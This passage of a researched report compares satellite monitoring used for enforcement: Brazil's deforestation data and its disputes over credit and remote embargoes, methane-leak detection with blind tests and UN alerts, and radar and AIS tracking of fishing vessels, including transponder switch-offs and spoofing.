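- If there was no clearing after the cut-off date, the farmer submits a technical report that says so. The farmer can also dispute the PRODES record through a channel that INPE has run for years.
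- If the clearing was illegal, the farmer can still qualify by presenting a plan to restore the land or bring it into compliance, such as a signed agreement with the authorities.

Farmers without any of these can't get subsidised credit for the property. If a breach comes to light after the bank grants the loan, the bank can reclassify the loan, and the farmer loses the official interest rate.

Formally, a farmer can respond before the bank makes a final decision, but the loan is delayed while the bank and INPE consider the response. Nassar says that INPE's reports take long enough to put the loan at risk. A loan that arrives after the planting season is worth much less to the farmer, even if the bank eventually agrees that the flag was wrong.

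The CNA took this complaint to the Supreme Court on 15 April 2026, and the case went to Justice Gilmar Mendes. According to Datagro, an agribusiness consultancy, the CNA argues that the rule presumes guilt and denies farmers due process, because they can prove their innocence only after the credit has stopped. It objects in particular that the rule sets no deadline for considering a farmer's evidence. The court does not appear to have ruled, and the postponement in May made the matter less urgent.

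The CNA's best point is its objection about deadlines. Its broader claim, that the rule unfairly reverses the burden of proof, is weaker, because a subsidised loan is a public benefit and people who apply for one normally have to show that they qualify. The CNA replies that under Brazil's forest law only an embargo can justify withholding credit, and that the state must establish whether a clearing was illegal. It is for the court to decide whether the council had the power to add its own condition.

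Nassar accepts that the rule gives farmers too little chance to defend themselves, but he thinks its biggest mistake was giving them no quick way to requalify. Agreements in the cattle industry and a grain-trading protocol in Pará also rely on PRODES but let farmers requalify faster, and he believes the rule would have met much less hostility if it had done the same. The comparison gives his view some support, but both schemes operate only in the Amazon, where he considers errors rare.

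### From disputing the data to disputing its use

In July 2019, as deforestation alerts rose, President Bolsonaro called INPE's figures false. Ricardo Galvão, the physicist who ran the institute, defended them publicly, and the government dismissed him in early August. PRODES later put the year's forest loss at about 10,000 square kilometres, the most in more than a decade.

The newer critics mostly accept the measurements. Datagro quotes one opponent of the credit rule as saying that the efficiency of PRODES is not in question, and that the problem is the legal uncertainty it creates for producers. The critics grew angrier as satellite data began to cost landowners money. After becoming environment minister in 2023, Marina Silva expanded the use of remote embargoes to make up for the shortage of inspectors. Ibama embargoed 544 rural properties in Altamira, a municipality in Pará with some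 of the Amazon's heaviest deforestation. In May 2025 a delegation of politicians and farmers from Pará, including Governor Helder Barbalho, went to Brasília to protest.

Lúcio Mosquini, a congressman from Rondônia, sponsored the bill that followed, PL 2564/2025, which originally banned remote embargoes. Mongabay reported that the version passed in May kept the ban and would require officials to confirm violations on the ground. However, Observatório do Clima, a network of environmental groups which opposes the bill, says in *Riscos da ofensiva legislativa contra a proteção ambiental* (2026) that the Chamber dropped the express ban. The approved text instead requires Ibama to notify the accused and let them submit explanations and documents before it imposes an embargo or other precautionary measure based on remote detection.

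The Senate has not yet voted on the bill. According to the Senate's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2025), the bill must pass through the constitution and justice committee and then the environment committee. The latest entry, from 18 August 2026, names Senator Jaques Wagner, a member of Lula's party, to write the first committee's report.

### A hearing before or after the embargo

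Mosquini told the Chamber that every citizen has a right to defence and due process. The case for his bill is strongest where an embargo is wrong and hard to undo. An owner with a valid state permit could lose a season's credit because Ibama's officers couldn't find the document, even though a letter would have cleared the matter up. Appealing afterwards helps little if the appeal takes months. Nassar, who defends satellite monitoring, writes that producers struggle to get embargoes lifted even after they have fixed the problem, and that the state loses its incentive to help them once it has imposed the penalty.

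Opponents of the bill reply that delay leads to more forest loss. Someone who learns that an embargo is coming can finish clearing the land or sell the cattle first. Observatório do Clima adds that the problem is worst on invaded public land, where it is often unclear who holds the land and therefore whom Ibama should notify. It calls the remote embargo central to containing land grabbing there. The group also objects to a passage saying that precautionary measures must not amount to penalties imposed in advance. Landowners could cite this passage to challenge the credit restrictions and buyers' boycotts that make an embargo effective.

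Silva, now a member of the Chamber, argued that the bill would put inspectors in danger. In March 2025 about 30 people ambushed five agents during an operation against illegal logging in an Indigenous territory in Amazonas state. The attackers set fire to a vehicle, and the agents hid in the forest to escape the gunfire. The danger to inspectors is a stronger argument against the original ban than against the text that the Chamber approved, which requires a notice rather than a visit. Even under the approved text, though, Ibama would still have to send people whenever it wanted to stop land clearing immediately.

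She also compared the bill to a rule that a speeding fine is valid only if a police officer delivers it in person. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that a remote image can't serve as evidence, but it doesn't address the complaint about timing. A driver can usually contest a camera fine before paying it, whereas an embargoed farmer loses access to credit straight away.

The harm from a notice period would depend on whether the clearing is still going on. During active clearing, even a two-week delay could allow hundreds more hectares to be cleared. If the land was cleared a year ago and is now planted with grass, the forest is already gone, and a short delay mainly lets the owner earn a little more from the pasture. Ibama could embargo active clearings at once and give owners of older ones time to respond, much as some European regulators respond to a remote signal with a warning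 or an inspection first. The Chamber's text, as Observatório do Clima describes it, requires prior notice in both cases.

Another bill keeps the immediate embargo but limits how long its financial effects can last if the environmental agency is slow. Senado Notícias' *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental* (2026) reports that the Senate passed PL 6531/2025 on 2 September. A landowner could ask to sign an agreement to bring embargoed land into compliance. If the agency did not reply within 60 days, economic penalties such as the block on rural credit would lapse automatically while the process continued. This shifts the consequences of delay to the agency and addresses Nassar's complaint more directly than prior notice would. However, an agency with too few staff could miss the deadline in bad cases as well as good ones, so people who had cleared forest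 illegally would get their credit back simply by applying for an agreement. The bill is now before the Chamber.

The Senate is also considering a bill, PL 1297/2026, that would create a national policy for using AI, sensors and drones to protect the environment. According to Senado Notícias' *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026), the bill would set up a digital system for gathering environmental evidence and detecting the risk of fires and deforestation, and would require human supervision of any decision with legal effects. The Senate's science and technology committee approved the bill on 4 November 2026, and it goes next to the environment committee.

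Human supervision would not settle the argument over embargoes, because Ibama's officers already check for a licence before they impose an embargo. The farmers object that the officer decides without hearing from them. A supervisor who sees only the image and the federal licence records will miss a permit held in a state agency's files, just as an automated system would.

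## Methane satellites and the response to their alerts

The United Nations sends governments free satellite alerts about large methane leaks. Recipients answered about 1% of them in 2024 and about 12% in 2025. Most methane alerts cost the recipient nothing, whereas a remote embargo in Brazil costs the landowner money from the first day. Blind tests suggest that satellites detect large leaks reliably enough to justify at least a phone call, so the low response rate probably has more to do with who receives the alerts and whether anything obliges them to act than with the reliability of detection.

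A tonne of methane warms the climate about 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but methane lasts only about a decade in the atmosphere, so cutting emissions slows warming quickly. Oil and gas companies also have a commercial reason to fix their leaks, because they can often sell the gas they save.

### From missing sunlight to a leak rate

Sunlight passes through the air, reflects off the ground and travels back up to the satellite. Methane strongly absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so ground beneath a plume looks slightly darker at those wavelengths than the ground around it. Analysts use a model that predicts how much light a given mixture of gases will absorb. They run it backwards to work out how much methane would account for the missing light, as Parson, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) explain in *Improving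 the Control of Methane Emissions Using Satellite Data*. The method needs reflected sunlight, so it fails at night and under cloud. It also usually fails over snow, which is too bright, and over open water, which is too dark.

This produces a map of the methane in the air, but a regulator wants to know how fast it is escaping. A small leak in still air can leave as much methane overhead as a large leak in a strong wind. Analysts therefore combine the map with the wind speed:

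**Leak rate = effective wind speed × mass of extra methane in the plume ÷ length of the plume**

Several research teams calculate the effective wind speed as 0.34 times the wind speed ten metres above the ground, plus 0.44 metres per second. For a plume 500 metres long that contains 100 kilograms of extra methane, a wind of 3 metres per second gives an effective speed of 1.46 metres per second and a leak rate of about 1,050 kilograms an hour. A wind of 4 metres per second gives a leak rate of about 1,300 kilograms an hour for the same plume. Analysts usually take the wind speed from a weather model, and an error in that speed causes an error in the estimated leak rate.

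No satellite combines a very wide view with high sensitivity. TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite, covers much of the globe every day but detects only enormous releases. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph strips 290 kilometres wide, but they record infrared light in broad bands, which makes methane's effect hard to separate from anything else that darkens the ground. Satellites run by the Canadian company GHGSat separate wavelengths far more finely and can detect leaks of 100–200 kilograms an hour, but their images are only about 12 kilometres across, so somebody has to decide where to point them.

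Analysts therefore use the two kinds of satellite together, an approach the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calls "tip-and-cue". They look for regions with unusually high methane in the wide-view data, then search detailed images of those regions or request new ones. They notify a government only when they can trace the methane to a particular facility.

### Blind tests with hidden releases

Researchers test how well satellites measure methane by releasing a known amount of the gas and asking satellite teams to estimate it. In a single-blind test, the researchers don't tell the teams how much gas was released.

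Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues (2024) describe such a test in *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*. In October and November 2022, organisers from Stanford University parked trailers of compressed natural gas in the Arizona desert and vented it through a metered stack as satellites passed overhead. They released up to about 1,500 kilograms of methane an hour, and none on some passes. Six teams from companies and universities analysed the images, often working from the same ones.

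When methane was present and an image was available, the teams detected the methane 46 times and missed it 41 times. They also correctly reported no methane 34 times and raised no false alarms. In another 13 cases, there was no image to analyse because the operator had not pointed the satellite at the site.

| Satellite | Width of view | Smallest release detected in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 290 km | 1,050 kg an hour |
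| Landsat 8/9 | 185 km | 1,390 kg an hour |
| PRISMA | 30 km | 414 kg an hour |
| WorldView-3 | 13 km | 33 kg an hour |
| GHGSat | 12 km | 401 kg an hour (the only release it recorded) |

Sentinel-2 and Landsat accounted for 25 of the 41 misses. Detection also depended on who analyzed the images. Using the same Sentinel-2 images, the German company Orbio Earth classified every valid release correctly, while a team from Nanjing University detected none.

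The teams were worse at measuring leaks than at finding them. Only 55% of their estimates were within 50% of the true rate. One company, Maxar, later discovered that it had misread a reference table, which probably made its figures 2.3 times too high. The teams were also overconfident, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 70% of the time. When the organisers gave them wind measurements from the site, their average error fell, but they narrowed their intervals too much, and these contained the true rate only 52% of the time.

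The teams raised no false alarms, but this was easier because they knew exactly where to look. In some images a pond and a highway produced signals as strong as the real plume. A team that knows the stack's coordinates can ignore those signals, but one searching a whole oil field might report them as plumes.

A larger test in 2025 did produce false alarms. *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* covers twelve satellite systems and fifteen teams of analysts. The organisers, from Stanford and the University of Michigan, revealed the true rates after each quarter, which gave the teams a chance to improve. The teams again knew the location. These are some of the totals for the year:

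| Team and satellite | Releases detected | False alarms when there was no release |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon Mapper, Tanager-1 | 31 of 31 | 0 of 5 |
| GHGSat, its own satellites | 47 of 51 | 1 of 9 |
| Orbital Sidekick, its own satellites | 18 of 29 | 2 of 31 |
| Orbio Earth, Sentinel-2 | 38 of 50 | 23 of 42 |
| Momentick, Sentinel-2 | 37 of 69 | 12 of 63 |
| UNEP, Sentinel-2 | 1 of 63 | 0 of 59 |

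Carbon Mapper, an American non-profit, and GHGSat use satellites built to detect methane. Both did very well, although they had few chances to raise a false alarm. The teams using Sentinel-2 had a much harder task because most of the releases were near or below that satellite's detection limit. Orbio Earth reported many faint signals, and it reported gas in more than half of the tests where there was none. UNEP's team reported very few releases and raised no false alarms.

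The settings Orbio Earth used in the test would be unusable for a wide search. If 1% of 10,000 sites were leaking, the company would issue 76 correct alerts and about 5,400 false ones at its test rates. It would presumably use a stricter setting outside a test. A Dutch team said it reported some faint plumes in the test that it would not have reported in routine work.

Methods based on AI raised false alarms in 19.2% of the cases without a release, compared with 4.1% for other methods, though the difference was statistically significant only for Sentinel-2 and Landsat. Two companies, Orbio Earth and Momentick, were responsible for 57 of the AI methods' 58 false alarms. UNEP also uses AI, but its analysts review the results, and it raised no false alarms with any satellite in about 100 cases. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes an AI model that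 reads data from a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. The model found five of seven test releases, and a sixth appeared on its methane map but fell just short of the threshold for reporting a plume. The choice of threshold, and whether a person checks the result, may matter more than whether the software uses AI.

Performance in the field is probably worse. The organisers of the 2025 test also examined 762 plumes that Tanager-1 recorded over the Permian Basin, a large American oil region. Small leaks should be more common than large ones, yet the number of recorded plumes dropped off below 200–400 kilograms an hour. Tanager-1 found every test release, but it is probably missing many real leaks. Industrial sites are also more cluttered than an empty desert. *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and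 colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test of eight commercial systems, including satellites, drones and ground monitors, at a TotalEnergies facility in France. Up to 11% of a system's detections were false, and most systems underestimated the size of the leaks.

These tests are still a good model for verifying AI training. A data centre could run a mixture of permitted and forbidden jobs known only to the organisers, and teams with monitoring tools could try to tell them apart. The methane tests suggest that the organisers should include plenty of runs with nothing to find and not tell the teams where to look.

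### The UN's alert system

UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) began as a pilot in January 2023 and now uses data from more than 30 satellite instruments. AI models flag possible plumes, and analysts check every one before UNEP sends an alert. The alert goes to an official nominated by the government or, if there is none, to the country's permanent representative to UNEP. If the facility's operator belongs to UNEP's reporting partnership for the oil and gas industry, it also receives the alert directly.

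According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UN press release on UNEP's July 2026 report, the AI flagged 80–85% of the plumes that analysts eventually confirmed and let the analysts process 12 to 15 times more data. The hit rate helps with planning staff time, since it suggests that AI alone would miss about one confirmed plume in six. But it doesn't measure the share of all leaks that the system detects, because nobody can count the plumes that both the AI and the analysts missed. It also doesn't show how many of the AI's flags the analysts rejected.

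By October 2025, UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts to 33 countries, and the response rate had risen from 1% to 12% in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025). UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies want to raise the rate to 80% by 2030, a level only ten countries have reached.

Response rates vary widely between countries. *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (Baker, 2026) reports that Argentina, Brazil and Mexico answered all their alerts in 2025, while Turkmenistan answered 21%. The United States received alerts about 350 sources, more than any other country, and answered 2%.

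UNEP publishes information on both replies to its methane alerts and repairs of the leaks. In *Invisible but not unseen*, it complains that governments and companies keep making new pledges but have been slow to use the tools that could help them cut emissions. But a low response rate does not necessarily mean indifference, since a company might fix a leak without telling the UN. A detailed reply might also say that the company has no plans to fix the leak.

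The number of leaks that stopped is therefore a better measure. By mid-2026, 41 sources in 11 countries had stopped emitting after UNEP sent alerts. One was an oil or gas well in the Argentine province of Chubut. In November 2024, UNEP detected it releasing about 4,200 kilograms of methane an hour. An inspection confirmed the leak, and the owner repaired it within weeks.

The alert clearly helped in Chubut, but it is harder to know how many of the other sources would have stopped anyway. The largest to stop in 2026 was a flare in Iraq, where operators had moved gas production to a newer facility. They might have made that change without an alert. Economists could use cloud cover to study this, as they did in the Amazon, by checking whether similar leaks last longer where clouds delay the alert.

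Even if the alerts were entirely responsible, their effect so far is small. The 41 sources had released an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. Oil, gas and coal operations worldwide released more than 129 million tonnes in 2023 alone, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by Parson and colleagues.

### Why most alerts go unanswered

Parson and colleagues argue that an alert leads to action only if it reaches someone who understands and trusts it and has the authority, capacity and motive to stop the leak. UNEP's alerts often don't reach someone who understands them, because the national contact usually works in the foreign ministry and knows little about oil wells. The alert doesn't show whether the release was an accident, routine maintenance or an emergency measure, so the official has to find someone who knows.

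Trust in the data depends partly on who produced it. Companies prefer information from their own staff or from firms they already work with, and regulators have their own rules of evidence. An official may hesitate to confront a national oil company over an image from a foreign satellite. The blind tests should increase trust, at least in the better instruments.

Some governments lack the staff to follow up on alerts, and others lack the power. If several companies have equipment close together, a regulator may need to send an inspector to find the source. If the source is an abandoned well, its last owner may no longer exist. A regulator may have no grounds to act, because many rules require companies to install certain equipment but set no limit on what escapes from it. Companies can also legally release large amounts of gas for safety or maintenance.

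A company that can capture and sell the gas has a motive to fix a leak, but one whose well has no pipeline nearby has little to gain from the repair unless it fears a fine or bad publicity.

The American figures suggest that who receives an alert matters a great deal. Carbon Mapper's published results, as reported in Parson and colleagues, are much more encouraging than UNEP's 2%. When Carbon Mapper contacts American oil and gas operators directly about large leaks, it gets a substantive reply and can later verify a repair about half the time.

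The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Carbon Mapper reports its own results and counts different leaks. Even so, the same industry in the same country seems far more responsive when the information goes directly to the people who can stop the leak.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) and UNEP have published a guide, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, to help governments pass alerts on to operators. An official assigns the alert, notifies the likely operator, waits for its reply, checks it and records the outcome. For the largest and most persistent leaks, the process should take 30 days, including ten for the operator to find the source and fix it or plan a repair. Less urgent cases get 60 or 90 days. The guide isn't binding, and the IEA advises governments to give their officials clear legal power to make operators respond.

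### The Super Emitter Program

The United States' 2024 methane rule for the oil and gas industry created the Super Emitter Program, which relies on outsiders to find releases of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour. Companies, universities and environmental groups can apply to the EPA for certification as notifiers, and they must use a remote-sensing method that the agency has approved.

A certified notifier that detects a large release has 15 days to report it to the EPA. The agency checks the report and sends it to the operator if it finds no problem. The operator must begin an investigation within five days and report the results within 15. The operator may find a leak, identify a release that the rules allow, or conclude that the methane came from somewhere else. The notice requires only an investigation and does not establish a violation, so a mistaken notice does far less harm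 than a mistaken embargo in Brazil.

Oil and gas companies objected strongly to the original proposal, under which notifiers would have contacted operators directly. They argued that the EPA was handing enforcement powers to private groups, some of them hostile to the industry. They also feared that outsiders would come onto their sites, and that unreliable readings would send staff on pointless searches and damage the companies' reputations.

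The EPA addressed many of these objections in the final rule. Notices must go through the agency, and notifiers must be certified, use approved methods, and have no right to enter a site. Operators can dispute a notice, and a notifier that repeatedly makes serious errors can lose its certification. These safeguards address the complaint about private enforcement fairly well, since only the agency can trigger the duty to investigate.

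The complaint about accuracy is stronger, but it applies mainly to estimates of a release's size. The best satellites rarely reported methane that wasn't there, yet even good teams often misjudged the rate by a third or more. A release measured at 120 kilograms an hour could easily be 80, which is below the legal threshold of 100. A leak of that size is still worth an operator's time to look for. Few satellites can detect releases as small as 100 kilograms an hour, so notifiers would need aircraft for many of the smaller ones.

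A notice could be correct even if a search finds nothing. The notifier has 15 days to report and the EPA needs time to check, so a short release may end long before anyone looks for it. Operators' pressure and maintenance records could settle some of these cases, but the operators keep those records themselves.

The programme has yet to be tested in practice. In 2025 the Trump administration extended several of the methane rule's deadlines and postponed the Super Emitter Program to January 2027. In April 2026 the EPA loosened the requirements for burning off and monitoring waste gas. Dewey (2026), in *EPA Finalizes Weakened Standards for OOOO Rules*, explains that the revision covered only those two issues, so the Super Emitter Program stayed in place. The EPA was already working on further changes, but Guillén (2026), in *EPA eases ‘discrete’ parts of Biden methane rule*, reported that it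 had not yet published a broader proposal.

The programme's legal basis is also uncertain. The EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases rested on its finding that they endanger the public, which it has withdrawn. Dewey notes that the agency did not explain in April why it could still regulate methane after deciding it could not regulate carbon dioxide from vehicles.

### Making companies want to measure

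Colorado gives oil and gas producers a reason to look for leaks before anyone notifies them of one. The state limits the greenhouse gases they may emit per unit of fuel they produce. A producer can use the traditional method of calculating emissions from its equipment and output, but the state then multiplies the result by a factor meant to correct for the usual underestimate. A producer that thinks the factor is too high can measure its emissions instead.

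This puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which is often best placed to reduce it. It works only if the factor is high enough to make measurement worthwhile. It also lets the company choose how to measure its own emissions, a weakness shared by monitors fixed in chimneys. Colorado therefore requires outside audits of these measurement programmes. Producers may use satellite data to supplement other measurements but can't rely on it alone. From 2027 they can propose their own methods, subject to the state's approval each year.

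The European Union is trying to influence producers beyond its borders. Its 2024 Methane Regulation requires companies that import fossil fuels to report on emissions at the source and on how producers find and repair leaks, according to Parson and colleagues. The EU can't order a producer in Turkmenistan to respond to an alert, but it can put pressure on the companies that buy the gas if leaks go unanswered.

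## Tracking fishing vessels by transponder and radar

An inspector who arrives late can still find a forest clearing or a gas well, but a fishing vessel can be hundreds of kilometres away by the next day, with its catch already on another ship. Many governments therefore require vessels to carry trackers, and researchers use satellite radar to look for vessels missing from the tracking data. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking data. Many of those vessels were not required to broadcast their position, so the figure does not measure illegal fishing.

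### Two kinds of tracker

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. Its original purpose was to prevent collisions, so the signal is public and unencrypted. Antennas on shore receive it from nearby ships, and satellites pick it up farther out. AIS works only if the ship has a transponder and the crew leaves it on.

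A treaty on safety at sea requires AIS on ships of more than 300 gross tonnes on international voyages. However, the country where a fishing vessel is registered can exempt it, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Sustainable Fisheries Management Begins with Vessel Tracking*. Global Fishing Watch is a non-profit that maps fishing from satellite data and campaigns for public tracking. It says that only about 2% of the world's 2.9 million fishing vessels carry AIS, but that those vessels do more than half of the fishing beyond 100 nautical miles from shore.

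A Vessel Monitoring System (VMS) reports a fishing boat's position privately to its regulator. It is harder to tamper with than AIS, but it often reports only every one to four hours, according to Stop Illegal Fishing (2025). At ten knots, a boat covers 40 nautical miles in four hours, enough to enter and leave a small closed area between reports. VMS also misses unlicensed boats that never had the equipment fitted, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Vessel Monitoring Systems*.

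Outsiders can use VMS data only if a government shares it. In 2017, Indonesia became the first country to publish its data, and Peru, Panama and Chile had followed by 2020, according to Global Fishing Watch. Norway has since joined them. Global Fishing Watch's *VMS Data Sources* explains that even when a government shares its data, the group generally needs written permission to use it for anything beyond the group's public map and analyses for that country.

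A boat's position can lead competitors to a good fishing ground, so owners have a commercial reason to keep it secret. Global Fishing Watch suggests publishing the data after a delay, or combining it so that nobody can pick out a single boat. Some boat owners in the United States object to compulsory trackers altogether and have challenged them in court.

### How radar finds a silent ship

Radar satellites send pulses down to the sea and measure the echoes. A metal ship returns a stronger echo than the sea surface, so it appears as a bright spot. Radar works at night and through cloud, unlike the cameras used to monitor the Amazon.

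Paolo and colleagues used images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, which show details down to about 20 metres. Two of these satellites together covered the world's coastal waters roughly every six days. The researchers' software marked a pixel as a possible ship if it passed this test:

**Brightness > average brightness of the surrounding sea + n × standard deviation of that brightness**

They set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the date. Suppose the surrounding sea has an average brightness of 10 units and a standard deviation of 2. With n at 16, a pixel must be brighter than 10 + 16 × 2 = 42 units to count. Rougher water has a higher standard deviation, which raises the threshold and makes small boats easier to miss.

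An image-recognition model then discarded spots that were not real objects and estimated the length of the rest. The researchers also removed oil platforms, wind turbines and areas with a lot of sea ice. A vehicle moving fast along a coastal road can appear more than a kilometre from the road in a radar image, sometimes in the water, so they excluded places where this could happen, which removed about 1% of detections.

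The next task was to find out which of the ships were broadcasting. This is harder than laying one map over another, because a ship rarely sends an AIS message at the exact moment the satellite passes. If it reported its position ten minutes before the image and ten minutes after, it could have been in many places in between. The researchers used a year of AIS data to work out where each type of vessel was likely to be a given number of minutes before or after a report. They then scored every plausible pairing of a broadcasting ship with a radar detection:

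**Match score = likelihood that the ship was at that spot × chance that radar would detect it × factor for how well the two lengths agree**

The computer accepted the best pairings first and removed those ships from the pool. It left a detection unmatched if no remaining pairing scored above a set threshold. Too strict a threshold makes tracked vessels look untracked, and too loose a threshold does the opposite. The researchers calculated that about 17 million broadcasts should have had a matching ship in the images, so they chose the threshold that produced that many matches. This should make the total roughly right even if some pairings are wrong. As with the manure estimates in Wisconsin, the method is better for measuring how common something is than for proving a case against one ship.

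### What "not publicly tracked" means

The study covers 2017 to 2021 and compares 23.1 million radar detections of vessels with 53 billion AIS positions. The images covered more than 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. On average, about 63,300 vessels were in these waters at any moment, and a little under half were fishing vessels. Between 72% and 76% of the fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21–30% of other vessels.

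| Test of the method | Result |
|---|---|
| Telling real objects from noise | 97.5% correct |
| Telling fishing vessels from others | 90.5% correct |
| Vessels over 50 metres detected | More than 95% |
| Vessels of 25–50 metres detected | About 80% |
| Vessels of 15–20 metres detected | About 60% |
| False positives among detections | At most about 2% |

There is no record of where ships were absent, so the researchers estimated false positives indirectly. They looked at waters far from shore with very little AIS traffic, off countries where most ships use AIS and reception is good. Even if every unmatched detection there was an error, the false positive rate across the whole dataset would be about 2%.

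The least certain step was identifying which vessels were fishing vessels. The radar images were too coarse to show nets, so the model relied on each vessel's length and surroundings, such as water depth, distance from port, temperature and nearby traffic. It was trained on vessels that broadcast AIS, and untracked vessels may behave differently. The researchers expect it to mistake some pleasure boats near wealthy cities for fishing vessels, and to classify some fishing vessels in parts of Southeast Asia as non-fishing.

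A vessel can be missing from public data for several innocent reasons. It may be exempt from carrying AIS, or it may be broadcasting where satellite reception is poor. Some governments restrict access to the data that antennas on their coasts receive. The vessel may also be reporting to its own regulator through VMS, so the authorities know where it is. Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are hidden* acknowledges that not all boats have to broadcast, although the word "hidden" in its title suggests deliberate concealment.

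The share also varies widely by location. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, studied vessels that fish the open ocean with very long lines of baited hooks. Those not broadcasting accounted for about 35% of the activity north of Madagascar but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

Patterns over time can be more suspicious than a single unmatched ship. From 2017 to 2019, the waters west of the Korean Peninsula had the densest fishing activity in the world, about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres, and public trackers had shown little of it. The number of vessels peaked every May, when China stops fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% after North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. That timing suggests Chinese boats moved there when their own season closed. The pattern would be a good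 reason to send a patrol, but the patrol couldn't use it to identify which boats to stop.

### Switched off or out of range

Radar can show that a ship was not broadcasting on AIS, but not whether the crew meant to hide. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to distinguish transponders switched off on purpose from bad reception by looking at vessels that normally broadcast and then stopped.

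They began with 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They excluded waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where crowded radio traffic and the switch from shore antennas to satellites cause many gaps. They also excluded places where satellites typically received ten or fewer messages per vessel per day, and gaps shorter than 12 hours, which can occur because few satellites are overhead. To confirm that a vessel's signal was being received well before the gap, they required at least 14 position reports in the preceding 12 hours. A gap that met all these criteria probably meant that someone had switched off the transponder.

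This left 55,368 suspected cases, which hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity. The researchers checked the rule against gaps that a satellite company had labelled, and 86% of the gaps the rule classified as deliberate were in fact deliberate. That percentage would be lower where deliberate switching-off is rarer. If the 86% rate holds for the whole dataset, about 7,750 of the suspected cases were not deliberate. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributed only 11–16% of the fishing activity missing from AIS to deliberate switching-off, and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage.

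The strict filters reduce false accusations but also allow some evasion. A crew that switched off its transponder for ten hours every night would never appear in the dataset, much as a rancher who cleared 20 hectares at a time was unlikely to trigger Brazil's original alerts.

Some of the gaps occurred where crews had an obvious reason to hide. Crews often switched off their transponders near refrigerated cargo ships, which can take on illegally caught fish at sea and mix it with legal catch. They also often did so near the edges of exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing. The share of switch-offs that occurred in zones with disputed boundaries was twice the share of fishing that occurred there.

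But some crews had lawful motives. Tuna boats often stopped broadcasting their positions near areas with many pirate attacks, where hiding is a sensible precaution. American trawlers off Alaska also stopped broadcasting, even though US authorities could still track them through VMS. Welch and colleagues think the trawler crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors.

One vessel switched off its own transponder but left another running on its fishing gear. The gear's signal showed that the vessel had met a refrigerated cargo ship while its own transponder was off. Both ships had permission to transfer fish there, though such a meeting is the kind of behaviour an investigator would fear.

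### False positions

A ship that broadcasts a false position is harder to spot than one that goes silent, because nothing appears to be missing. Nautilus' *How Illegal Fishing Ships Hide* (2024) describes a trawler off Mauritania whose signal jumped impossible distances in an instant. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the environmental group SkyTruth, suspected that the crew was mixing real and false tracks to give itself an alibi. He had earlier found a Russian oil tanker whose AIS signal placed it nearly ten miles from another tanker when the two were almost touching.

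Oceana's *AIS Spoofing Factsheet* (2023) lists some ways analysts at Global Fishing Watch catch false positions. They look for tracks that cross land, such as one that showed a large fishing vessel sailing through Colorado. They also check whether the satellite that received a signal could have picked it up from the ship's reported position. For large vessels, they can look at a radar image to see whether the ship was there.

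Someone other than the crew may be responsible for a false track. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes realistic AIS tracks for naval ships that were actually elsewhere. Satellite images confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven countries, including a British aircraft carrier whose track showed it leading five other warships past Ireland. A prosecutor who relied on AIS alone could in principle charge a crew whose ship had never left port.

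Interference with GPS, the satellite signal ships use to find their position, can also make an honest crew broadcast a false position. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for such interference in data from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. They flagged vessels that seemed to be on land, moved faster than 60 knots, or appeared more than five kilometres from where their previous course should have taken them. They then checked whether other vessels nearby had the same problem at the same time, because a transmitter that drowns out GPS affects many ships at once, while a single false track could come from a faulty transponder or a dishonest captain.

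They found 31 hotspots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of GPS interference. One was in the Red Sea, where false positions appeared months before the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground there in May 2025. A captain accused of entering a closed area near one of these hotspots would have a reasonable defence. The evidence of interference is weaker in other places. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which describes a similar tool, warns that AIS data alone can't establish who caused a false position, and that some of the tool's flags around Amsterdam and Stockholm may be data errors.

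### Two views of fishing in protected areas

In July 2025 *Science* published two studies that used the same kind of radar and AIS data to look for industrial fishing in marine protected areas. Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025) used their encouraging conclusion as their title, *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) found industrial fishing in nearly half of the coastal protected areas it examined.

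| | Raynor and colleagues | Seguin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Areas studied | Only those that ban industrial fishing | All levels of protection |
| Period | 2017–2021 | 2022–2024 |
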